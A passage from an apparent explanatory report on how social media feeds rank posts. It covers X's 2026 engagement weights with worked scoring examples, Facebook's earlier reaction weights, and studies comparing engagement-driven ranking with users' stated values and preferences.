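Wang and Joachims propose a separate threshold for each group, set so that the pool contains, on average, at least a chosen number of relevant items from that group. Because nobody knows the true number of relevant items, the method uses a cautious lower estimate, which it can calculate even from partial and biased records of user behaviour. Where the records are sparse, the estimate is lower, so the method admits more items. It then looks for the smallest pool that meets all the targets. The guarantee holds on average, so a particular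 user's pool may still fall short. Someone also has to choose the groups and the targets, which the method takes as given.

Many fairness methods need to look through every item, which is impossible when a platform spreads millions of them across many servers. *FairSync* (Chen Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by tracking how much exposure each group has had. A central computer regularly sends the servers a short list of adjustments to help groups that have fallen behind. In tests on two public datasets, FairSync reached the minimum exposure for each group while keeping retrieval accurate.

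An unbalanced pool can also undermine random ordering, a standard way to share out attention equally. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022) showed that random ordering can produce more inequality than ranking by relevance. For example, say ten users each have one place in the feed and a pool of two posts. A celebrity's post is in all ten pools, and the other post in each pool comes from a different small account. A random choice gives the celebrity five views on average and each small account half a view. If nine of the users would find the small account's post more relevant, ranking by relevance gives the celebrity one view and nine of the small accounts one view each.

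The celebrity's advantage in the random case comes entirely from being in every pool. Bower and colleagues propose an adjustment to the final ranking that reduces inequality whether or not the pools are balanced, and they tested it on simulated data and a standard public dataset. The adjustment can spread attention more evenly among the retrieved posts, but an account that appears in no pool still gets no views.

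## Relevance scoring: turning predicted actions into one number

The candidate pool for one user may contain a friend's holiday photograph, a stranger's argument about rents and a clip from last night's match. To put such different posts in order, a recommender needs a common measure, and most large feeds use predictions of what the user will do. X combines its model's predictions for each post into one score with a short formula:

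**score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₙpₙ(u, i)**

Here p₁(u, i) is the probability that user *u* will take the first action, such as a like, on item *i*, and w₁ is the weight for that action. Actions that the company wants to avoid, such as reports, have negative weights. xAI's *x-algorithm*, the public repository for X's feed code, describes the final score as a weighted combination of this kind. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023 that Twitter used the same standard type of system as most major platforms. Instagram's Explore page also ranks items by how likely the user is to take actions such as liking or saving them, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*.

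Designers choose which actions the model predicts and how much each action counts in the formula. The model learns the probabilities from records of behaviour, so nobody decides that a particular user has a 3 per cent chance of liking a particular post. But people set the weights, and they can change them without retraining the model. Narayanan explains that Twitter had to publish its 2023 weights separately from its code because it stored them elsewhere so that it could adjust them often.

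Only the ratios between weights affect the order of the posts. If X multiplied every weight by ten, every score would be ten times larger and the order would stay the same. One therefore has to compare a like's weight of 0.5 with the other weights to know how much a like affects the ranking.

### Choosing what to predict

A single neural network usually makes all the predictions for a post. Whenever the platform shows someone a post, it records which actions followed, and training compares these records with the model's estimates. A common penalty for each action, using natural logarithms, is

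−log(p) if the user took the action, and −log(1 − p) if the user did not,

where p is the estimated probability. If the model gave a reply a 2 per cent chance, the penalty is 3.9 when the user replies and 0.02 when the user doesn't. Over many viewings, the total penalty is lowest when the estimates match the real rates, so that about two in every hundred posts with a 2 per cent estimate do get a reply. A user can like a post and also reply to it, so the probabilities for one post need not add up to one.

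Designers still decide which actions go on the list. Narayanan noticed that Twitter's 2023 formula appeared to leave out passive behaviour, such as pausing over a post while scrolling. He approved of this, because a feed optimised for such behaviour will promote trashy posts that people can't help staring at but would never share. X's 2026 formula does count viewing time.

Someone also has to define each action. According to *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), X counts a "quality view" only if the video lasts at least ten seconds. A six-second video cannot earn that part of the score, even if many people watch it to the end. Antipov reports that X also counts negative reactions towards ranking only when the post reached the user through the home feed. If members of a group chat all open a post from a shared link to report it, their reports should not affect recommendations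 in the same way.

A model can make predictions that don't affect the score. X's model estimates whether the user will visit the author's profile, but in August 2026 that estimate had a weight of zero. JOPR found that the yes-or-no estimate of whether the user will linger on a post also had a weight of zero, although the estimate of how long they will linger does count toward the score.

### X's weights since August 2026

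X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov and Foreground Digital give the same figures for that date. The December figures are less certain because they come from one outside reader's AI-assisted tally of X's later releases.

| Predicted action | 13 August 2026 | Early December 2026, where recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Share the post by copying its link | 20 | 20 |
| Reply | 5 | – |
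| Quote | 5 | – |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | – |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Open an outside link | 0.2 | – |
| Each second of viewing time | 0.004 | – |
| Visit the author's profile | 0 | – |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

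The reply weight rises to 20 for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other. X also adjusts the total score, for instance by reducing it for posts from strangers.

Viewing time has the smallest weight in the table apart from zero, but X multiplies this weight by a number of seconds instead of a probability. Ten seconds of expected viewing adds 0.04 to the score, the same amount that an 8 per cent chance of a like added in August. JOPR cautions that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its estimates. Even so, the size of the weights alone does not show which actions matter most.

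The weight for "not interested" has changed at least four times, from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The first two changes increased its magnitude by exactly 10 per cent, and the last by 5 per cent. Given these round percentages, engineers seem to have adjusted the weight by hand and checked the results, rather than using a formula to recalculate it from fresh data.

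Between August and December, X's penalty for a "not interested" response shrank relative to the weight for a like. The "not interested" weight grew by 29 per cent, but the like weight grew by 42 per cent, so the former fell from 86 to 79 times the size of the latter. The penalty did grow relative to the weight for shares by copied link, which stayed at 20.

In November X also added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says the ranking ignores predicted replies for posts with the reply label, which would amount to setting the reply weight to zero for those posts only. By early December X was looking up these labels for the top 200 posts in each request, but the public code did not show whether the final switch was on.

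### Two posts and one changed weight

Suppose post A is a photograph of a friend's new baby and post B is a stranger's argument about rents. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are those of August 2026. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses four actions and ignores the later adjustments.

| Action and weight | Chance for A | Adds to A | Chance for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
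| Like (0.5) | 0.08 | 0.040 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Reply (5) | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.060 |
| Copied link (20) | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
| Report (−234) | 0.00002 | −0.005 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
| **Score** | | **0.065** | | **0.038** |

The photograph ranks above the argument. If engineers raise only the reply weight, from 5 to 20, the argument ranks higher, scoring 0.218 to the photograph's 0.125.

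Without the reply term, A leads B by about 0.067. B's chance of a reply is higher by 0.008, so each unit of reply weight closes the gap by 0.008. The scores are equal when the reply weight is 0.067 ÷ 0.008, or about 8.4. An engineer who sets the weight to 9 instead of 8 makes the user see B before A, probably without having either kind of post in mind.

Copying the link has the largest positive weight in the example, but it doesn't affect which post ranks higher. Both posts have the same predicted chance of that action, so it adds the same amount to each score, and doubling the weight wouldn't change their order. A weight affects the order only to the extent that the predictions it multiplies differ between posts.

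The report term, however, decides the result at the August weights, even though the user has only a one in 5,000 chance of reporting B and a one in 50,000 chance of reporting A. Without that term, B would win by 0.085 to 0.070. The like weight also matters, because at December's 0.708, with the other weights unchanged, the reply weight would have to reach about 9.7 for B to overtake A.

### Why a weight is not a price

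Soon after the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) repeated a similar reading from Business Insider, in which replies earn "around 5 points per action". Both readings treat the weights as points added or subtracted for actions people have already taken on a post.

X's formula multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take the corresponding action. It does not subtract 234 from a post's score when somebody reports it, or add 0.5 when somebody likes it. According to Antipov, X's engineers added a long comment to the code on 14 August to correct that misreading.

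A report can still affect the score indirectly, by changing what the model predicts. X's engineers wrote that a reaction mainly influences recommendations to people who behave in similar ways. Suppose a report raises the estimated chance that people who behave like the reporter would also report the post from 0.00002 to 0.00003. The post's score for them falls by about 0.0023, as much as if their chance of liking it had fallen by roughly half a percentage point. For people with different habits, the score might hardly change. JOPR adds that coordinated reports could still affect moderation and other systems outside the formula, so the published code does not show that mass reporting is harmless.

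The likes a post has already received can also affect its score, but only by changing the model's prediction of what a new viewer will do. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, explained that Twitter's model took a post's early engagement as one of thousands of inputs, and that this kind of real-time data came to dominate the predictions as it accumulated. xAI likewise lists engagement counts among the data that X's current system gathers about each candidate.

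The negative weights are large because the actions are rare. According to X, the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. If a report had a weight of −0.5, the same size as the like weight in August, the average report term would be less than a thousandth the size of the average like term and would almost never change the order of two posts. Even at −234, the average report term is less than half the size of the average like term (234/1,000 = 0.234, compared with 0.5).

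Foreground Digital explains clearly that the formula uses predictions, not counts. A few paragraphs later, though, it warns that one report, mute or "not interested" outweighs many likes. Evidently it is hard to stop reading the weights as points for each action a post receives, perhaps because that reading suggests something definite for people to do.

### What a weight reveals about priorities

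X said it released the code so people could judge for themselves "whether the system is fair", Social Media Today reported. The weights help with that because they show how the ranking trades off predicted actions against each other.

The ratio of 468 can correctly be read as the number of expected likes X was willing to give up to avoid one expected report. Suppose X could fill a million places in people's feeds with either of two sets of posts, and the second set would bring 468 more likes and one more report. If the model's estimates were accurate and nothing else differed, the two sets would have equal total scores under the August weights. By December the ratio had fallen to about 330. Engineers may have set the report weight high only because reports are rare, but the ranking makes the same trade whatever their reason.

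The ratio between two actions' weights does not show how much either one shapes the feed. According to Foreground Digital, X's engineers wrote in a comment above the weights that the numbers reflect both how much the company cares about an action and how often people take it. In August a copied link had 40 times the weight of a like, but for post A in the example it is 1/160 as likely, so it adds a quarter as much to the score. To work out which action has more influence across the platform, an outsider would need to know how common each one is and how much its probability varies from post to post. Foreground Digital advises making posts that people forward and calls this "the whole game", which goes well beyond what the weights can support.

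Readers also can't tell from the weights why engineers chose them. X's penalty for a likely mute is almost twice its penalty for a likely block, although most people would consider blocking more serious. Perhaps users mute less often than they block, or perhaps X found that mutes are better evidence about the post and blocks are better evidence of a quarrel between two people.

Zero and negative weights are easier to interpret. An engineer who gives profile visits a weight of zero has decided that they should not count, at least for now, and a negative weight for mutes means that the company does not treat every reaction as a success. Narayanan welcomed the large weight on negative feedback in Twitter's 2023 formula because it let users improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they didn't want, though he thought platforms should offer clearer controls.

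The weights also leave out whatever the model has learned. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the new code less transparent than it first appears, because the trained model can contain a bias that the visible code doesn't show. Of the two example posts, if the model overestimated the chance of a reply to the argument, at 1.8 per cent instead of 1.2, the argument would outscore the photograph by 0.068 to 0.065 at the August weights. A model that made this mistake about all angry posts would promote them, even though the formula is the same for every post. Changing the code that trains the model might not help much, since Narayanan points out that two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

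### Facebook's reactions and Twitter's replies

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and relatives. The weights for each type of interaction became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents. A like counted 1, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare counted 5, and a substantial comment counted 30. Emoji reactions, including the angry face, had counted five times as much as a like since 2017.

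Facebook's formula could reward anger without anyone at the company favouring it. Giving emoji reactions more weight than likes was reasonable, because choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than tapping "like" and fewer people do it. But every emoji had the same weight, so the formula rewarded a post as much for making people furious as for making them laugh. Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to 4 in 2018 and to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and were as active as before.

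The final cut to the angry emoji's weight shows more about Facebook's priorities than the original 5 did. A weight of 5 could have reflected effort, rarity or a preference for strong feelings. Rarity cannot explain why Facebook cut that emoji's weight to zero while others kept a positive weight. The company no longer wanted to promote posts for making people angry.

Twitter's 2023 formula also favoured conversation. Narayanan called it the first engagement formula that a major social media platform had published. Messing reports that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found it in an explanatory file that came with the code and remarked that it was very similar to Facebook's. A repost had a weight of 1 and a like 0.5. Messing gives weights of 27 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, while *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives 13.5 for a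 reply. Narayanan notes that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing the code, so both figures for a reply could be right. The weight for reporting a post was about −369, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter article from May 2026.

Under the 2023 weights, the argument about rents would have scored higher than the baby photograph. With a reply at 13.5 and a report at −369, and leaving out copied links and answered replies, the argument scores 0.103 and the photograph 0.087. With a reply at 27, the gap is larger. In August 2026 a like had half the weight of a repost, as in 2023. Its weight had risen relative to a reply, which had at least 27 times the weight of a like in 2023 but only ten times in August 2026. Hutchinson wrote that likes now count for less at X, but neither of these comparisons shows that.

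Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts. Messing found that this could double a post's score among people who didn't follow the subscriber and quadruple it among those who did. Narayanan warned against treating these multipliers as estimates of reach. A higher score changes which posts people see, and their reactions change later predictions, so the audience could end up less than twice or more than four times as large. Only Twitter could have measured the effect on reach, by running an A/B test.

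Some pages from 2026 present the 2023 weights as current. A list that gives a reply 13.5 or 27, or an answered reply 75, probably dates from 2023. According to Messing, some accounts in 2023 also published numbers from Twitter's search software as the feed's weights, although Twitter used them only to find candidates. Even an accurate list goes out of date quickly. The August 2026 weight for a like was wrong by December.

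## Engagement as a stand-in for what users care about

X's formula adds up predicted likes, replies, shares and seconds of viewing, but most people open an app for company, news, a laugh or help with a problem. The platform has to infer from their behaviour whether they got what they came for.

Engagement has several advantages as a proxy. Every visit produces some, so a platform can learn about people who would never answer a survey. It arrives within seconds, which matters for news that goes out of date within hours. Faking engagement in bulk is hard, though far from impossible, because a convincing fake audience needs thousands of accounts that browse like ordinary people. Engagement is also tied to a platform's commercial success. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter's internal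 A/B tests showed that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a reverse-chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first.

But people also act from impulse, anger and habit, which are hard to distinguish from interest using the platform's logs. Lerman adds that people with too much information fall back on rules of thumb, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. If so, a crowded feed can make a model's predictions more accurate but a poorer guide to what people want.

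### Users with inconsistent preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled a platform that aims only to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. They showed that such a platform could still make its users worse off. Each user in the model makes decisions in two ways, called System 1 and System 2 after a distinction in psychology. System 1 is impulsive and takes the next item whenever that item is tempting enough. System 2 looks ahead and compares the feed with other uses of the time, but it decides only when System 1 isn't tempted.

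A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose each worthwhile item gives System 2 a benefit *b*, and the time it takes would have been worth *c* elsewhere. After each worthwhile item there is a chance *q* that the next one is worthwhile too. Once the feed has run out of worthwhile items, System 2 wants to stop, but before each further item there is a chance *p* that System 1 takes it anyway. These extra items cost time and bring no benefit. On average, then:

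items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (b − c)/(1 − q) − c × p/(1 − p)

The table uses invented figures, with *b* at 3 and *c* at 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| More worthwhile | 0.95 | 0.50 | 21 | 39 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| Much more tempting | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |

If engineers make the original feed more worthwhile, viewing and the benefit both nearly double. Making the original feed more tempting instead raises viewing by 73 per cent but cuts the benefit by 42 per cent. Both changes would pass an A/B test that counted only items viewed.

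At a *p* of 0.96, the net benefit falls to −4. System 2 is then better off never opening the app, so the user quits, and viewing drops from about 30 items to none. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare this to going cold turkey. The risk of users quitting gives a company some reason to track retention as well as viewing, but in this example retention doesn't fall until almost all the benefit has gone.

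The model assumes that System 2 is the better judge of a user's interests, which not everyone will accept. It also can't show how often real feeds are more tempting than worthwhile. To find that out, researchers have to compare what a platform promotes with what its users say they care about.

### What X amplified in 2024

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for 715 American users of X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited the users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party to make the sample resemble the US population. The users answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. They also installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and their Following feed, which holds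 posts from accounts they follow.

A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers estimated how much expressing each value raised or lowered a post's chance of appearing in For You. They used only posts from accounts the user followed, to separate the effect of the ranking from the user's choice of whom to follow, so their main result does not cover posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

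The ranking amplified posts about following rules, keeping society secure and preserving tradition, values that Schwartz groups under "conservation" (not in the environmental sense). It also slightly amplified posts about openness to change. The ranking demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability, concern for all people or protection of nature, as well as posts about power and achievement.

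Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare these results with people's own priorities. It equals 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if one list reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and this did not differ by party. The correlation between users' stated values and the values that the ranking amplified was −0.150 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132), so the ranking had a weak tendency to amplify values that users considered less important.

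| Correlation of stated values with the values in ... | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts users thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The party difference appeared in both samples, but the replication found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans. The evidence that the ranking suited Democrats less well than Republicans is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worked against everyone. Members of both parties also believed the feed matched their values better than it did.

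Likes and reposts agreed fairly well with what people said they cared about, but replies did not, and Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of the gap. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement they recorded, but in 2023 a predicted reply had at least 27 times the weight of a like. If all the other engagement had been likes, replies would supply about two-thirds of the weighted total at 27 to one, and about 42 per cent at the ten-to-one ratio of August 2026.

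The suggested mechanism is a feedback loop. A Democrat sees a post that offends their values and replies to object. The model learns that this user replies to such posts and shows them more, and the user objects again. Republicans may be less prone to the loop because the posts they reply to are somewhat closer to their own values.

The study was observational, however, and the same pattern could arise without any loop. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement across X as a whole also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A model that uses popularity as evidence could promote those posts to Democrats even if no Democrat had ever replied to one. The data on individual behaviour are also thin, covering 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people over 24 hours. Only about 65 of these (6.8 per cent) were replies. The weight X gave replies in late 2024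 is not public either. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test with more data.

Some accounts of the study overstate its results. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But likes and reposts, which make up most of the recorded engagement, correlate with agreement. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, is more careful in the same article. He explains that people engage sometimes because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, and that platforms misread both as a wish for more.

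### More weight for friends' posts

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, partly agreed with the diagnosis. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts that provoke anger), but that this was "no longer true". In July 2026, X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost if it's a friend's post", which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

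In X's published code, the reply weight for mutual follows rises from 5 to 20, a fourfold increase rather than "15x". Bier may have meant the 15 that X adds to the weight. He had introduced the change as a "small tweak", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, and explained at the time that X's algorithm had lacked data about mutual follows, so replies felt like a "battleground" among people who didn't know each other.

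The change could plausibly reduce ragebait without lowering the weight on strangers' posts. Suppose a user has a 1 per cent chance of replying to a friend's holiday news and a 3 per cent chance of replying to a stranger's provocation. Before the change, replies added 0.05 to the score of the friend's post and 0.15 to the stranger's. Afterwards, they add 0.20 to the friend's, which moves it ahead, other things being equal. But if a friend posts the provocation, replies add 0.60 to its score instead of 0.15. People with few mutual follows will notice little difference.

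The only support for the size of the reduction is Bier's own post. He did not explain how X identified ragebait, over what period it counted, or whether it ran an A/B test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz provides a limited outside check in *twitter thoughts for you* (2026). Accounts he followed supplied 27 per cent of his For You feed in April and 37 per cent of its first 300 items after the change. The share from other accounts therefore fell from 73 to 63 per cent, or by about one-seventh. For ragebait to fall by nine-tenths in a feed like his, the added posts from followed accounts would have had to replace almost exclusively the angriest posts, or the remaining posts from other accounts would have had to become much milder. That is possible, but one person's feed is not enough evidence to tell, and X may have changed other things between April and July.

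Epstein and colleagues' results don't refute Bier either. Their data predate the change by almost two years, and they measured the values that posts expressed, not ragebait.

Mowshowitz thinks the feed improved a lot, though one user he quotes complained of seeing only posts from mutual follows. He would go further and have X's AI model, Grok, judge from each reply whether its writer was glad the original post existed, so that angry replies would count for less or even against the post. X has tried cruder measures, including a setting that Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, found built but switched off in the December 2026 code. The setting, which X calls "negativity", would cut strangers' posts by 70 per cent if they drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. This proxy would also make mistakes, because a recipe or a missing-person notice might get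 many reposts for its likes.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues asked people about individual posts instead of general values. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from. They rated the emotions in each tweet and their own reactions, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

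The engagement ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. They also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading the political tweets that the ranking selected, people felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own.

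Milli and colleagues expected the engagement ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its rankings on whether people came back. Readers were a little happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier (0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious. Engagement seems to go with strong feelings of several kinds.

Users wanted the tweets selected by the engagement ranking slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD, but wanted its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 SD. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what users wanted overall, but a bad one for political tweets. It is hard to attribute this result to users getting what they chose, because it holds after accounting for whom they follow and is based on their own judgement of each tweet.

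In a further analysis, the researchers built a third feed from the same pool of about twenty tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, the attacks became much rarer and the feed no longer tilted towards the reader's own side.

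The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the study captured their feeds at single moments. Milli and colleagues also point to a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changes to the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. People who feel worse about their political opponents after reading one tweet may not feel that way for long.

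### Signals from outside ordinary use

Many platforms also use evidence about the item itself, such as the estimated chance that it is clickbait in the formula that Brown reproduces. Some of these estimates begin with paid raters, who judge a sample of posts against written guidelines. Engineers train a quality model on the raters' labels and use it to score every other post. A post's label is usually the same for every reader, so it reflects the judgement of whoever wrote the guidelines. Platforms also collect the judgements of individual readers. A platform might ask "How interested are you in this post?" beneath a small sample of posts, and it also learns from buttons such as "Show less".

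Few users answer surveys, so companies train a model to predict how the rest would answer. Each training example pairs an answer with the data the platform had about the user and the post at the time. The model might learn that people with a certain viewing history tend to consider celebrity gossip a waste of time even though they open it. It then estimates how likely a user who has never seen a survey would be to answer "yes" about each post. The ranking score includes that estimate with its own weight, like the other predictions.

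With the reply weight at 20, the argument about rents in the earlier example scored 0.218 and the baby photograph 0.125. If the survey model predicts a 60 per cent probability of a "yes, worth my time" for the photograph and 30 per cent for the argument, any survey weight above 0.31 would put the photograph back on top.

This method uses a few people's survey answers to predict how everyone else would answer, but people who answer surveys may differ from people who don't. The model also relies heavily on past behaviour as input, so when answers are scarce, it may predict little more than engagement.

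Even so, companies seem to have found surveys useful. *What we know about using non-engagement signals in content ranking* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop of 18 experts with experience across seven major platforms. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, the experts agreed that many platforms had built models of survey answers into their rankings, and that using surveys in ranking can improve retention. They also agreed that posts which do well in surveys tend to do well on integrity metrics, which track problems such as harmful or deceptive content. The experts knew of internal experiments that outsiders can't check, so this is informed testimony more than published proof. Still, it undercuts the assumption that a company must lose users by listening to what they say they want.

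### Are stated preferences any better?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say they want, and for good reasons. People give answers that make them look good, and their answers often fail to predict what they do. A viewer who asks for documentaries but watches quiz shows might just like quiz shows. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Someone can rank caring above tradition on a questionnaire and still want to read an angry argument about schools, so a mismatch between a user's general values and the posts a feed amplifies isn't always a fault in the feed.

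*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* addresses part of this objection with an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But those who got the second kind felt their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and more inclined to use it again. People inclined to return may not do so, but the result suggests that engagement ranking, which depends on immediate choice and enjoyment, can miss things that matter to both a company and its users.

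Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to avoid flattering self-description by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to assemble a news feed for an imaginary person instead of for themselves. The participants had often engaged with low-quality news despite saying they wanted better. They built feeds that were higher in quality than an engagement-maximising feed, and found them more satisfying, though they still included some entertaining and popular posts. Because the researchers left out people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, the study can't show how common the gap is.

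Users' behaviour and their survey answers tend to mislead in different ways, so it helps to use both. Anger can drive up replies, and people can exaggerate their taste for documentaries out of vanity, but doing well on both measures is better evidence that users value a post than doing well on either alone. Some biases remain, though. In Milli and colleagues' study, people who had time to consider each tweet still preferred those from their own political side. Ziv Epstein, the lead author of the X study, told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a real danger, although he guessed that many people do care about seeing a range of views. Because a better survey could just measure users' reluctance to hear from opponents more accurately, a company that wants them to encounter civil opponents may have to make that a separate goal.

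## Pursuing several goals at once

Every large platform already has many goals, and exposing users to civil opponents would add one more. Users want posts worth their time, creators want an audience, and advertisers want customers but don't want their brands shown next to violent videos. Regulators want less harmful material. The company wants both short-term income and long-term users. Cunningham and colleagues note in their 2024 workshop paper that platforms may care about the quality of posts for reasons besides keeping users, including ethical conviction and pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press.

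Even a company that cared only about income would have to balance goals, because a change that raises clicks today can lose users later. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. YouTube later gave lower scores to tabloid-style videos and others it considered trashy. After three weeks watch time was down 0.5 per cent, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group without the change.

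Facebook ran the opposite test by removing many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. The biggest effect came from removing the terms for clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to carry advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. These cases show that quality can raise retention, but they don't show how often it does, because companies have more reason to publicise quality changes that succeeded than ones that failed.

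### Sixteen objectives

In *Recommendation Power*, a legal and economic analysis of the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Franck and Peitz (2026) sort the goals behind recommendations into sixteen categories. The first, independent advice, is a benchmark and means roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend. The other fifteen are objectives that may lead a platform to depart from it.

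| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice |
| Immediate gain | Earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own products; extracting more from end users; sponsored recommendations; creating space for advertisements; learning users' preferences |
| Future gain | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand to suit operations; making users depend on the company's other services; protecting the platform's position as a gateway |
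| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; integrity and safety |

Engagement and retention are in the same category, so a debate about engagement alone leaves out most of the list. Departing from independent advice isn't necessarily bad, since the list also includes public interest and safety. Few people would object to a platform showing everyone a flood warning, even though it isn't what each person would most enjoy.

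Outsiders usually can't tell which objective explains a particular ranking. Gamba and colleagues cite an audit that found Amazon's recommenders favoured the company's own-brand products over comparable ones from other sellers. That fits a goal of selling its own products, but a company might also promote them because they arrive sooner or customers return fewer of them. In a companion paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), Franck and Peitz warn that the same practice can serve different purposes, and that a difference in ranking does not by itself show the reason for it.

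### What "healthy" engagement means

Phrases such as "healthy engagement" and "platform health" have no agreed definition. In Lawfare, several people who work on Instagram's policies argue that companies must think about "platform health", including "healthy and enjoyable connections", if they want their platforms to last. Raja and colleagues list platform health and retention as long-term business metrics. Both descriptions present health as a means to the platform's survival or success, though the people who use these terms may also care about users' health for its own sake.

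Such phrases usually refer to a set of metrics for individual posts, including classifier scores for toxicity or spam, the share of views that go to posts breaking the rules, and survey answers. Facebook has asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". An internal analysis in 2020 found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2 per cent, got fewer "good for the world" answers and more "bad for the world" answers than average.

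The quality of survey metrics depends on how well models predict the answers of people who never responded. At the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper, five of the seven platforms said they already used such surveys, and one reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Predictions this weak are poor evidence of whether a particular person will like a particular post, but they can still improve the average feed when a platform applies them billions of times.

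Well-being itself is harder to use as a metric. The workshop's participants found that ranking changes seldom affect users' satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A team can therefore meet its targets for healthy engagement without any evidence that users feel better.

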